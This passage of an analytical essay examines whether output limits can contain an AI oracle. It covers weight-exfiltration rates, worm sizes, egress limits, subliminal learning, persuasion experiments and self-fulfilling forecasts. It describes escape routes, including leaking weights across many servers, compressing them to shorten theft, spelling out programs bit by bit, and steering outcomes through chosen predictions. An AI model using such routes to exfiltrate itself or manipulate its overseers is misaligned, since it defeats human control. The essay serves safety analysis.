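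The operators must also know how people will respond to each answer. The derivation assumes a fixed response, because it assigns one amount of harm to each combination of answer and state. Suppose engineers test every design an oracle recommends, but stop testing after fifty good recommendations. The oracle's own answers have then made the baseline for the next answer much higher than it was at the start. The bound still holds if the operators treat all fifty-one answers as one long output, but at one bit each, the multiplier is then 2^51, or more than two quadrillion.

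The baseline also has to be the harm that random answers would do among people who trust the oracle and think the answers are its own. If people knew that a chemical compound had been picked at random, nobody would manufacture it, and the measured harm would be almost zero. If the same people thought that a superintelligence had recommended the compound, they might manufacture tons of it. This matters most for self-fulfilling predictions. If depositors would empty any bank the oracle named, naming one at random would ruin it every time, however rare bank failures were before.

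Even a sensible procedure for finding good answers may leave the baseline high. In the discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer*, a forum post about getting useful work from an untrusted AI, a critic objects that there are many orders of magnitude more ways for a system to be insecure than secure. The reply is that people should use the method only for goals where a large fraction of the adequate solutions would not lead to the AI's release. This condition is reasonable, but it rules out many of the tasks people would want a superintelligence to do, and someone still has to judge what the fraction is.

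Operators could try to measure the baseline by secretly replacing the oracle's answers with random ones and watching what happened, but every trial would risk the catastrophe they wanted to prevent. If they completed a million independent trials without a catastrophe, they could say with 95% confidence that the baseline was below about three in a million. That would justify a limit of 8 bits if they wanted a risk of no more than one in a thousand per answer. Showing directly that the baseline was as low as 10^-12 would take about three trillion trials, so anyone who relies on such a figure must derive it by understanding what the permitted answers can cause.

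## Which harmful payloads are too large for the limit, and which fit under it?

Harmful payloads differ in size by a factor of more than ten billion. A modern encryption key is often 256 bits long, the size of 32 characters of ordinary text, while a large AI model takes up trillions of bits. An output limit can therefore make it hopeless to steal the model but hardly delay the theft of a key.

A secret key is close to the smallest payload worth stealing. An oracle that gives one ten-bit answer a day could send a 256-bit key in 26 days. It could also stop after 22 days, when an accomplice would have 220 bits and could try every possibility for the other 36 in about 19 hours on a computer that tests a million keys a second. No useful limit on answers offers much protection against this, so operators do better to keep the key away from the oracle.

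### A worm of 376 bytes

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without anybody's help. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer or Sapphire began infecting machines that ran certain Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the whole program was 376 bytes (3,008 bits), about the length of a short paragraph. With the addressing information it needed to cross the internet, it was 404 bytes and fitted into a single packet.

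Moore and colleagues tracked the worm by recording the traffic it sent to blocks of monitored addresses. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and estimated the true total at 75,000 or more, because errors in the worm's code kept them from detecting some machines. Many sites began to block the traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but didn't limit the spread, since the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect.

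Slammer contained no instruction to steal or destroy anything. It did harm because every infected machine sent out copies as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, mentions that data-entry terminals failed at the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington, as did part of Bank of America's cash machine network. At the peak, infected machines tried more than 55 million addresses a second. At 404 bytes per attempt, that is about 178 billion bits a second. An output limit at the source would have applied only to the first copy, because infected machines sent all the others.

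The damage thus depended mostly on the systems Slammer reached. Microsoft had released a fix before the flaw became public in 2002, and if everybody had installed it, the same 376 bytes would have infected no machines. The researchers also think the worm would have done far more harm if it had carried a malicious payload, attacked a more widespread flaw or targeted a more popular service. Of these changes, only the malicious payload would clearly have needed extra code. Code Red, a worm of about 4,000 bytes, infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, but the number of infected machines took about 37 minutes to double. It was ten times as long as Slammer and infected nearly five times as many machines, but it spread far more slowly, so the length of a program is a poor guide to the harm it can do.

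The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, but its creator had to add less than that. *Inside the Slammer Worm* reports that much of the code came from a published example. Someone who already had that example would have needed only the changes to it, so operators can't find the smallest dangerous message by measuring finished programs.

A worm is still hard to send through a very narrow channel. At ten bits a day, sending Slammer would take about ten months. But a chatbot's 500-word reply is about 3,000 bytes, enough to hold the whole program seven times.

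### How long a model's weights would take

A model's *weights* are the numbers that it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Suppose that a model has one trillion weights and that each takes up one byte. The total is

10^12 × 8 = 8 × 10^12 bits

A complete copy takes about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, and about 25 years at 10 kilobits a second. The table compares this with smaller payloads, and its program sizes exclude addressing information. Moore and colleagues put Nimda, another early worm, at 60 kilobytes.

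| Payload | Size in bits | At 1 megabit a second | At 10 kilobits a second | At ten bits a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 0.0003 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 26 days |
| Slammer | 3,008 | 0.003 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 10 months |
| Code Red | about 32,000 | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds | 9 years |
| Nimda | about 480,000 | 0.5 seconds | 48 seconds | 130 years |
| Weights of a large model | 8 trillion | 93 days | 25 years | 2 billion years |

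A developer could make stealing the weights take a year by limiting output to about 250 kilobits a second, which still allows thousands of words of text every second and is enough to run a business. Making the model take a year to output Slammer would require a limit of about 8 bits a day, which would reduce the model to an oracle that picks one item a day from a list of about 300. The claim that an output limit makes a model safe therefore means something very different under each limit.

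### When a small leak is enough

Carrara's doctoral thesis, *Air-Gap Covert Channels* (2016), studies how information can escape from computers that have no connection to each other, and it draws a distinction that explains much of this difference. In what Carrara calls a *fixed-source system*, such as one that depends on an encryption key, security fails once a fixed amount of information has leaked. A *continuous-source system* fails only if information leaks faster than some rate, because it produces sensitive material so quickly that a slow leak is out of date before it is complete. Carrara's examples include companies that will soon publish their inventions in patent applications anyway.

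A low average rate doesn't guarantee safety for a fixed-source system either. Carrara describes a channel that takes one unit of time to send its first bit, two units for the second, and twice as long for each bit as for the one before. Its long-run average rate is zero, so by the usual measure it has no capacity. But if the unit is one second, the channel delivers a 20-bit key in about 12 days. For systems of this kind, Carrara prefers a criterion that specifies how many bits may leak, within what time and with what accuracy.

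Carrara was writing about secrets, but much the same is true of a harmful program. An incomplete worm is useless to an accomplice who can't supply the rest, and it starts to work only when the last few bytes arrive. A low rate only delays when the accomplice has the whole program. The delay helps if the operators use it to find the leak or to patch the machines that the program would attack, as the owners of the unpatched databases could have done before Slammer.

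Model weights can be in either group, depending on the output rate. They are a fixed amount of information, and a thief with a tenth of them would probably not have a working model, but they are so large that stealing them all can take longer than they stay valuable. If a developer replaces its best model every year, a thief who needs 25 years gets an obsolete model, while one who needs 93 days gets a model that is still close to the best available. At a low enough rate, weights become similar to Carrara's continuous case, where the secret loses its value faster than it leaks.

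### Limits on outgoing data in practice

An *egress limit* caps the rate at which data may leave a computer network. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, began using such limits with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of stricter rules for models that might give serious help to makers of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic guards the models' weights closely because someone who stole them could run the model outside the company's monitoring and safeguards.

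The limits apply to the secure computing environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a thief must either send an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and block, or send the weights very slowly. Anthropic also found that setting limits forced its staff to work out how data was leaving its internal systems. This helped them detect and respond to suspicious activity, a benefit that does not depend on how low the limit is.

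In May 2025 Anthropic described these controls as "preliminary" and, unlike most of its security measures, experimental. It did not claim that they already made theft impractical, but it expected to lower the rates over time until a thief who had broken into much of the system would still find it very difficult to take the weights before somebody noticed. It also said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that egress limits were a step in that direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still lists controls against the theft of weights among the ASL-3 protections. Its sabotage scenarios include a model that copies its own weights out and operates on its own.

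*Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) makes a proposal close to the goal of noticing a theft in time. Its measure, called steganographic capacity, reflects how much can leak before anybody detects it. By that standard, a limit of 1 megabit a second with an alarm that reliably goes off on the second day is better than a limit of 100 kilobits a second with no alarm. The thief gets about 2% of the weights under the first limit and all of them, after two and a half years, under the second.

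*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a forum post, proposes a stricter limit, a cap on the total amount of data that the servers running a model for its users may upload. If the cap were smaller than the weights, even an attacker with complete control of the servers could not get the weights out through them. The post grants that such a cap might not be feasible, but argues that even then the attacker would need a substantial share of the upload capacity, which might be a serious obstacle in itself.

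Whether the cap is feasible depends on how much data the service sends to its users. Suppose a million people each receive 2,000 words of text a day, at six bytes a word. The servers then send about 1.1 megabits a second, and a thief who took another megabit a second would nearly double the traffic. With 100 million users, the servers send about 110 megabits a second, so the same theft would add less than 1% and still finish in 93 days. This larger service sends more data in a day than the weights contain, so a cap on the total could not stop the theft without also stopping the service. Some services send mostly pictures and video, which would hide a theft even better.

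A limit on each machine can mislead in a similar way, because a popular model runs on many servers at once. If a developer limits each server to 10 kilobits a second, stealing the weights through one server would take 25 years. A thief who controlled 1,000 servers could take a different part of the weights from each, at a combined 10 megabits a second, and finish in about nine days. To prevent this, the limit has to cover all the data leaving the building.

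A thief could also shorten the theft by compressing the weights, since the copy doesn't need to be exact. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 would lose some quality but halve the time. That could matter if it cut the theft from 93 days to 46, but probably wouldn't if it cut it from 25 years to a little under 13. A developer who wants a limit to remain effective as compression improves should therefore choose one that looks excessive at first.

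In 2024, the American research organisation RAND published a report on protecting weights, written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues with the head of the security company Irregular. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, estimates which would be feasible for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five levels of security. An egress limit covers only attacks in which the weights leave over the network. It does not stop someone from walking out with a storage device, and a one-terabyte disk fits in a pocket. This is one reason Anthropic combines the limit with other controls, such as requiring a second person's approval for any access to the weights. Even then, the ASL-3 protections do not aim to stop insiders with privileged access or states that target Anthropic specifically.

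### Knowledge that fits in a few lines

An AI developer's weights are worth stealing, and so are the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to this knowledge, which is scattered across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some of it fits into a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Ten lines of 50 characters each are 4,000 bits, slightly more than Slammer, and would take less than half a second to send at 10 kilobits a second.

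An egress limit designed for weights is therefore no use against this kind of theft. The report instead recommends compartmentalizing information so that few people and systems hold a complete insight. To defend against the most capable states, a developer might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on travel and remote work, some of which could take years to prepare. A thief would still need data and a great deal of computing power to turn such an insight into a working model, but a rival laboratory or a hostile government may already have both.

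Help with weapons can require a lot of output. Biosecurity specialists consulted by Anthropic emphasised that most ways an AI could contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve long processes and repeated conversations. Anthropic therefore did not design its ASL-3 filters to block single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, although the filters often do block them. On this view, dangerous instruction takes many pages, so a limit of a few bits a day would be a real obstacle. It would be less of an obstacle for an expert with only one problem left to solve. Anthropic's assessment is not evidence about such an expert, because it concerns people with a basic technical education.

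### Training another model on the outputs

Someone who cannot copy a model's weights can still collect its answers and train another model on them. This passes on some of the original model's abilities without looking like theft, because the answers are the service's normal output. It can also pass on traits that nobody intended to copy and that people cannot find by reading the answers.

The evidence for this comes from experiments on *subliminal learning* by Cloud and colleagues (2025), described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the resulting data, which did not mention cats. The student sometimes acquired the preference, and when asked about its favourite animal, it gave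 replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they trained GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 family through OpenAI's service, and they also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) showed it in Gemma-3-4B-it, a smaller open model. A fondness for cats is harmless, but the experiment would be worrying if a harmful trait could be passed on the same way, because people who checked the numbers for dangerous content would find none.

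The cause is disputed. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. If this is right, developers may be able to avoid the problem by using another training method. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not reveal how it does this training for its customers, so it is harder to tell whether this explanation also applies to the GPT models.

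These experiments show that harmless-looking data can pass on a trait, but they do not test how much data is needed, which is their main weakness as evidence about output limits. Specifying the trait might take very few bits, since a choice among 32 favourite animals takes only 5, but that does not mean a student could learn it from a message that short. A training set of 10,000 lines, each with ten three-digit numbers, would come to roughly 4 million bits. An ordinary chatbot could send that in minutes at 10 kilobits a second, while an oracle limited to ten bits a day would need about 1,100 years.

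So the experiments give reason to worry about AI systems that write freely, but they are only weak evidence that an oracle choosing from a short list is dangerous. Much also depends on how people use the answers. The number sequences had no effect until someone trained a model on them, and operators can forbid training on an oracle's answers whatever length limit they set.

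## Can a short text or a single prediction do harm through its readers?

Even if nobody trains a model on an oracle's answers, the oracle is useful only if somebody reads them. A few words can have a large effect if readers respond by selling shares, running for shelter or withdrawing their savings. Two false alarms, neither written by an AI, show how quickly this can happen.

### Two false alarms

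On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. KQED quotes their message as "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." That is about 70 characters, or 570 bits at 8 bits per character. According to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, share prices plunged for three minutes, briefly taking $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The turmoil lasted about five minutes, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that by about 1:13 p.m. shares, bonds and oil were trading close to their earlier prices.

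The same words from an unknown account would probably have had no effect. The AP had nearly 2 million followers and a reputation for checking its facts, and users shared the message about 4,000 times before Twitter suspended the account, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Trading programs may then have made the fall steeper. In *Tweet Retreat*, Gandel (2013) reports that Eric Hunsader, who ran a market research firm, believed people made the first trades. High-frequency trading programs usually respond within thousandths of a second, but these did nothing for about 15 seconds. Once prices began to fall, programs that follow the market joined the selling, and Hunsader estimated that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. This is one analyst's account, and R&D World cautions that nobody knows exactly what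 caused the crash.

The second false alarm came from Hawaii's emergency management agency. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, it sent phones and television stations across the state an 88-character alert: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The employee who sent it had mistaken an exercise for a real threat. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that the agency did not require a second officer to confirm such an alert.

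The agency took much longer to correct the mistake than to make it. According to MPR News (2018), it told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, but posted nothing for the public until 8:20. The governor repeated that post four minutes later, a delay he blamed on not knowing his Twitter password. The agency did not send a correction through the alert system itself until 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

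Meanwhile, many people thought they were about to die. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), the record of a hearing held that April, one father put his child into a storm drain, and workers ran and drove out of the base at Pearl Harbor after its sirens went off. A television station also displayed a banner reading "PACOM confirms", which suggested that the US Pacific Command had verified the threat. People who looked for a second source could therefore find one that was equally wrong. So many people called the emergency number that many calls never connected, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

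The durations probably differed because reporters could ask the White House whether there had been an explosion, and its press secretary soon denied it, whereas people in Hawaii had no way to check whether a missile was coming. An oracle's forecast may be even harder to check, because nobody can refute a prediction about next month until then. And if the oracle had been right a hundred times before, its readers would have good reason to act at once.

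A ten-bit limit would have prevented an AI from writing either message, but a short answer can convey the same information if the question already contains the details. If officials ask an oracle whether a missile is on its way to Hawaii and broadcast the result, a "yes" has the same effect as the 88-character message.

### What persuasion loses when messages get shorter

An emergency alert works because people are supposed to obey it immediately. To be let out of its box, an oracle would usually have to persuade an operator who had time to think, and a limit on length seems more promising there. Experiments with current language models give some idea of how much less persuasive shorter messages are, although even the short messages tested are far longer than a low-bandwidth oracle's answers.

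*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a language model that tried to persuade them, while some read a single 200-word message that a model had written. Afterwards they rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

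GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.94 points further in conversation than with a single message, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. A single message therefore had about 71% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o (1 divided by 1.41) and about 66% with GPT-4.5, so limiting a model to one message removes only about a third of its effect. But a 200-word message is roughly 9,600 bits, nearly a thousand times as long as a ten-bit answer.

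Another part of the study more closely resembles an oracle that picks from a list. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, a persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the trained version picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. A choice among 12 replies carries at most 3.6 bits. Selecting replies this way increased the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by an average of 2.32 points, and raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9.

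This is evidence that an AI can influence people by choosing among texts it did not write. The increase of about half is small compared with the factor of 12 that choosing among 12 options can allow in theory. The increase was even smaller for commercial models, averaging 0.63 points, possibly because their replies were so similar that there was little to choose between. All the replies came from models that were already trying to persuade, so the result is weak evidence about lists that people have written to be neutral. An AI that was better at predicting human reactions might have more influence by choosing from the same 12 replies.

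*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of a cap on length. The preprint, from researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other institutions, covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models were more persuasive than every group they competed with: ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

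Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

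In the same round of the experiment, the researchers also made the AI write at the length and speed of a human debater. The table compares the results. The AI's shifts are calculated from the reported differences between the AI and the coached debaters.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a reply | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | less than 1 second | about 13.8 points |
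| AI with limits | 55 | 92 seconds | about 9.7 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 points |

The limits cut the AI's messages by about four-fifths and its effect by about 30%, which removed its advantage over the coached debaters. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from each. Even with the limits, the AI wrote about 350 words per conversation, or about 17,000 bits.

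The likely explanation is that the limited AI had room for fewer arguments. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. The claims did not have to be true to change minds. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

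If the number of claims matters this much, very short answers should persuade very little. Extending a straight line through Hackenburg and colleagues' results for 37 and 12 claims, on their logarithmic scale, gives a rough estimate of less than one point for the effect of a single claim. I would not rely on that estimate, because it lies far outside the data and the participants had no special reason to believe their chat partners. The AP hoax contained only two claims, but the people who acted on it thought it came from a trusted news agency.

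The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters for an election campaign, but less for containment, because an operator only has to be wrong once. In another experiment from the same study, the AI got people to act on the spot. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who had talked with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The charity already had the money when the researchers followed up some four and a half months later and could no longer detect either effect on a new decision to donate.

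No study has tested the kind of superhuman persuader people worry about when they discuss boxed AI. The models in the 2026 experiments outperformed expert humans, but they seem to have done so mainly by writing more, and at human length and speed they only matched the experts. This is some evidence that today's models are not more persuasive per word, but it is weak evidence about a system that understands people far better than any debater does. The participants were paid volunteers discussing British politics or a charity, and none had instructions to resist. The results are average changes of opinion, whereas an oracle trying to escape would need one message that works on one person. Nobody has tested answers of a few bits from a source that its readers trust.

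### A forecast that ruins a bank

A prediction can be self-fulfilling without being persuasively written. Suppose regulators ask an oracle whether a bank will fail this month, publish the answer, and give the oracle a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The bank is fairly sound, but it couldn't repay all its depositors at once. The table shows what happens after each possible announcement.

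| Announcement | Bank fails | Bank survives | Oracle's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank will fail" | 99% | 1% | 0.99 |
| "The bank is safe" | 5% | 95% | 0.95 |

The oracle announces, with one bit and without lying, that the bank will fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank almost certainly fails. The announcement raises the oracle's expected reward by 0.04 and the chance of failure by 94 percentage points.

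The bound based on baseline harm applies to this case but offers little protection. If the regulators chose the announcement by tossing a coin and depositors believed it, the bank would fail 52% of the time. The oracle raises that to 99%, close to the doubling that one bit allows. The answer is already one bit and can't be shortened, so the regulators have to change something other than its length.

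They might fine the oracle each time a bank fails. With these numbers, a fine of just over 0.04 is enough to make "the bank is safe" the better answer. But the oracle would then have a direct interest in what happens to the bank, and a larger fine could make it hide real danger. Suppose a weaker bank has a 50% chance of failing if the oracle calls it safe and a 99% chance if the oracle predicts failure. With a fine of 2, the oracle's expected score is −0.99 for predicting failure and −0.5 for calling the bank safe. It therefore calls the bank safe, and people leave their savings there despite the 50% chance of failure. The fine may prevent some failures, but the regulators can no longer treat the oracle's answer as a forecast.

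A reward for accuracy can also lead an oracle to withhold a useful warning. Suppose a bridge has a 60% chance of collapsing if nobody acts, but engineers would close and repair it if the oracle predicted a collapse, which would reduce the chance to 1%. A prediction of collapse would then have a 1% chance of being right, while a prediction that the bridge will stand would have a 40% chance, because nobody would repair it. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore predicts that the bridge will stand, which leaves the risk of collapse at 60%.

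Altair's point that accuracy may not determine which forecast an oracle makes also applies to banks. If any of ten sound banks would fail once the oracle predicted its failure, an oracle with a hidden aim could choose which bank fails without making its forecast less accurate.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction*, a paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), gives a general theory of such cases. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the thing it predicts. In ordinary statistics, the data come from a fixed source, but in this theory the source depends on which predictor people use. A predictor that fitted last year's data may therefore not fit the data that appear after its release.

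A simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke contains a simple example. Each company ends up with 70% of the profit it would have made anyway, plus 60% of whatever profit the oracle predicts. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, investors and customers respond and the profit comes to 7.8. The forecast was too low. If the oracle predicts 7.8 for an identical company the next time, the profit is 8.88. Continued corrections lead towards 10.5, where they stop, because

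0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5

Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its forecasts produce would not change it. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable predictor if the data respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In the example, each extra unit of predicted profit adds only 0.6 units of real profit, so the corrections get smaller. If it added more than one unit, each correction would create a larger error and the forecasts would keep climbing. The stable forecast of 10.5 is exactly right, but it is 75% higher than the profit the company would have made without an oracle, and the predictor can reach it without planning ahead or wanting anything.

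A predictor that takes its own influence into account may settle on a different forecast. Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor *performatively optimal* if no other would have a lower error once the effect of its forecasts is included. The optimal forecast need not be stable or even honest, as a variation on the bank example shows.

Suppose that the oracle has to state the probability *p* that the bank will fail, and that depositors react in proportion, so that the true chance of failure becomes

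*f*(*p*) = 0.05 + 0.94*p*

This gives 5% if the oracle announces 0 and 99% if it announces 1, as before. The only honest forecast is the one that is still true after people hear it. Setting *p* equal to *f*(*p*) gives *p* = 5/6, or about 83%.

The regulators penalise the oracle by the square of its error. If the bank fails, the penalty is (1 − *p*)², and if it survives, the penalty is *p*². This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster who can't influence the outcome does best on average by stating its true expectation. With influence, the expected penalty is

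*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*²

For the honest forecast of 83%, this comes to about 0.139. For a forecast of 0 it is 0.05, and for a forecast of 100% it is 0.01. The oracle therefore predicts that failure is certain. That prediction raises the true chance of failure from 83% to 99%, so it exaggerates the danger only slightly.

This happens because scoring rules give even an honest forecaster a large expected penalty when an event is hard to predict. For a fair coin, the best possible forecast is 50%, and its penalty is always 0.25. A forecaster that can influence the event can lower its penalty by making the event more predictable. For example, a forecast that drives away all of a bank's depositors makes the bank's fate very easy to predict.

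Researchers later asked whether a better scoring rule could keep forecasters honest. In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. For an event with two possible outcomes, such as failure or survival, they show how to build rules whose best forecasts are as close to honest as one likes, if the forecast's influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes, so the result doesn't extend to a choice among several stocks or banks.

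Even an honest forecast can be harmful. Depositors may ignore a small announced risk but all panic at a larger one. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failure if the oracle announces anything up to 30%, and a 99% chance if it announces more. Then 5% and 99% are both honest forecasts, because each is correct once depositors have heard it. The squared-error rule gives the first an expected penalty of about 0.048 and the second about 0.010, so the oracle announces 99%. A rule that guaranteed honesty would still allow either forecast, even though the bank would probably survive the first and almost certainly fail after the second.

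### Questions whose best answer stays the same

Operators can try to avoid questions of this kind. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question good if its correct answer doesn't depend on whether anyone knows the answer. They consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. They also describe an intermediate kind, *top answer preserving* questions, for which announcing an answer may change events but doesn't change which answer is best.

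The definition adds a blank answer, ∅, to the list of permitted answers *L*. Giving it means staying silent. *R*(*o*′) is the reward for answer *o*′, and E is the expected value. A question is top answer preserving if

argmax E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax E(*R*(*o*′))

where "argmax" means the answer in *L* with the highest expected reward. On the left, the oracle stays silent, and *o*′ is the answer that would have scored best given how events then turn out. On the right, the expected reward for each answer includes the effect of announcing it. If both sides pick the same answer, the oracle's influence gives it no reason to answer differently.

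The question about the bank fails this test. Suppose the bank would survive 97% of the time if the oracle announced nothing. The best answer is then "the bank is safe", but when the announcement can affect the outcome, "the bank will fail" scores higher, at 0.99. The bridge question also fails, because the best answer without an announcement is "it will collapse", but the oracle scores higher by announcing that the bridge will stand.

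Now suppose that the government insures deposits, which makes depositors less likely to run, and a prediction of failure leads to failure only 60% of the time. The oracle can expect 0.60 for predicting failure and 0.95 for calling the bank safe, so "the bank is safe" is the best answer on both sides. Deposit insurance has made the question top answer preserving, although the regulators changed neither the oracle nor the permitted answers.

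Unlike the bound based on baseline harm, this condition works only if the oracle pursues the reward. A hostile oracle could still predict failure, and the bank would then fail 60% of the time.

The condition also doesn't limit the size of the effect. An oracle might name the share that would have risen most without its prediction, by 5%, and its readers might then bid the price up by 50% before it collapsed. The oracle's answer would still be the best one, but investors who bought at the top would lose money.

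Small differences in influence can break the condition in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose that, if the oracle's choice were never announced, its expected reward would be 0.80 for picking a large company and 0.78 for picking a small one. Announcing the large company adds only 0.01, because readers can hardly move its share price. Announcing the small company adds 0.06, because its shares trade rarely. The expected reward is now 0.81 for the large company and 0.84 for the small one, so the oracle will tend to recommend companies whose prices its readers can move. Investors who check its record will see excellent predictions that their own purchases helped to make come true.

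To test the condition in advance, operators would have to know both what would happen if the oracle stayed silent and how people would react to each answer. They can observe only one of these outcomes for any one event. They could compare many similar events, withholding the answer in some and publishing it in others, but people may react differently once the oracle becomes famous. With a counterfactual oracle, which gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer, operators would not need to predict these reactions to know what the oracle will say.

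Questions about events that people can't influence meet the condition easily. An oracle that predicts whether an asteroid will pass within a certain distance of the Earth next month can't make the asteroid come closer by answering "yes", as long as nobody can deflect it.

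## How much information really gets out?

An oracle can't bring an asteroid closer by predicting its path, but its operators will probably ask about other things too. Each answer releases more information, so an oracle limited to ten bits per answer can release far more than ten bits in total. Information also gets out in ways nobody intended, such as through how long the oracle takes to reply.

### Checking one part before asking for the next

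Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a remedy for when two oracles each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer. The operators ask the first oracle for its half, check it, give the oracle its reward and shut it down before asking the second. The first oracle's episode has then already ended, so it can't gain from a message that the second one completes.

Suppose a machine has 1,024 parts in 32 cabinets, and one part is faulty. The first oracle names a cabinet, and engineers test whether the fault is there. The second oracle then names one of the 32 parts inside. If either oracle lies, a test reveals it.

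Suppose chemists have numbered 1,024 compounds at random and want to know which would make the best drug. One oracle gives the first five binary digits of that compound's number, and a second oracle gives the last five. The first five digits narrow the choice to 32 unrelated compounds, but testing those 32 would not show whether the best of all 1,024 was among them. The operators can't reward the first oracle until they have the rest of the number, so both oracles could benefit from a dangerous message that they complete together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can break into smaller ones and check separately.

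Checking also leaves an oracle less room to choose. An answer that names one of 32 cabinets gives the engineers 5 bits of information, but if only one cabinet would pass the test, the oracle can't use its answer to convey anything else without getting caught. If two cabinets contained faults, it could name either, so it would have one bit of free choice. With two acceptable answers at each stage, the two oracles could produce only four acceptable pairs instead of 1,024. This works only if the check comes before anybody else reads the answer, because a wrong answer can still convey a message to whoever reads it.

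### Spelling out a program one bit at a time

Some critics argue that even a yes-or-no oracle is dangerous if people keep asking it questions. Any procedure, including one for taking over the world, can be written as a string of zeros and ones. The oracle could answer honestly until people trusted it and then spell out the procedure in its later answers, returning to honesty whenever somebody became suspicious.

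The arithmetic is right, but a string of yeses and noes does nothing until somebody runs it as a program. A user might deliberately ask for a harmful program and then ask whether its first bit is 1, whether its second bit is 1, and so on. Getting the Slammer worm this way would take 3,008 questions. That would take a person a little over eight hours at one question every ten seconds, and software about three seconds at a thousand questions a second. Against such a user, a limit of one bit per answer gives almost no protection unless the operators also control who may ask questions and how many.

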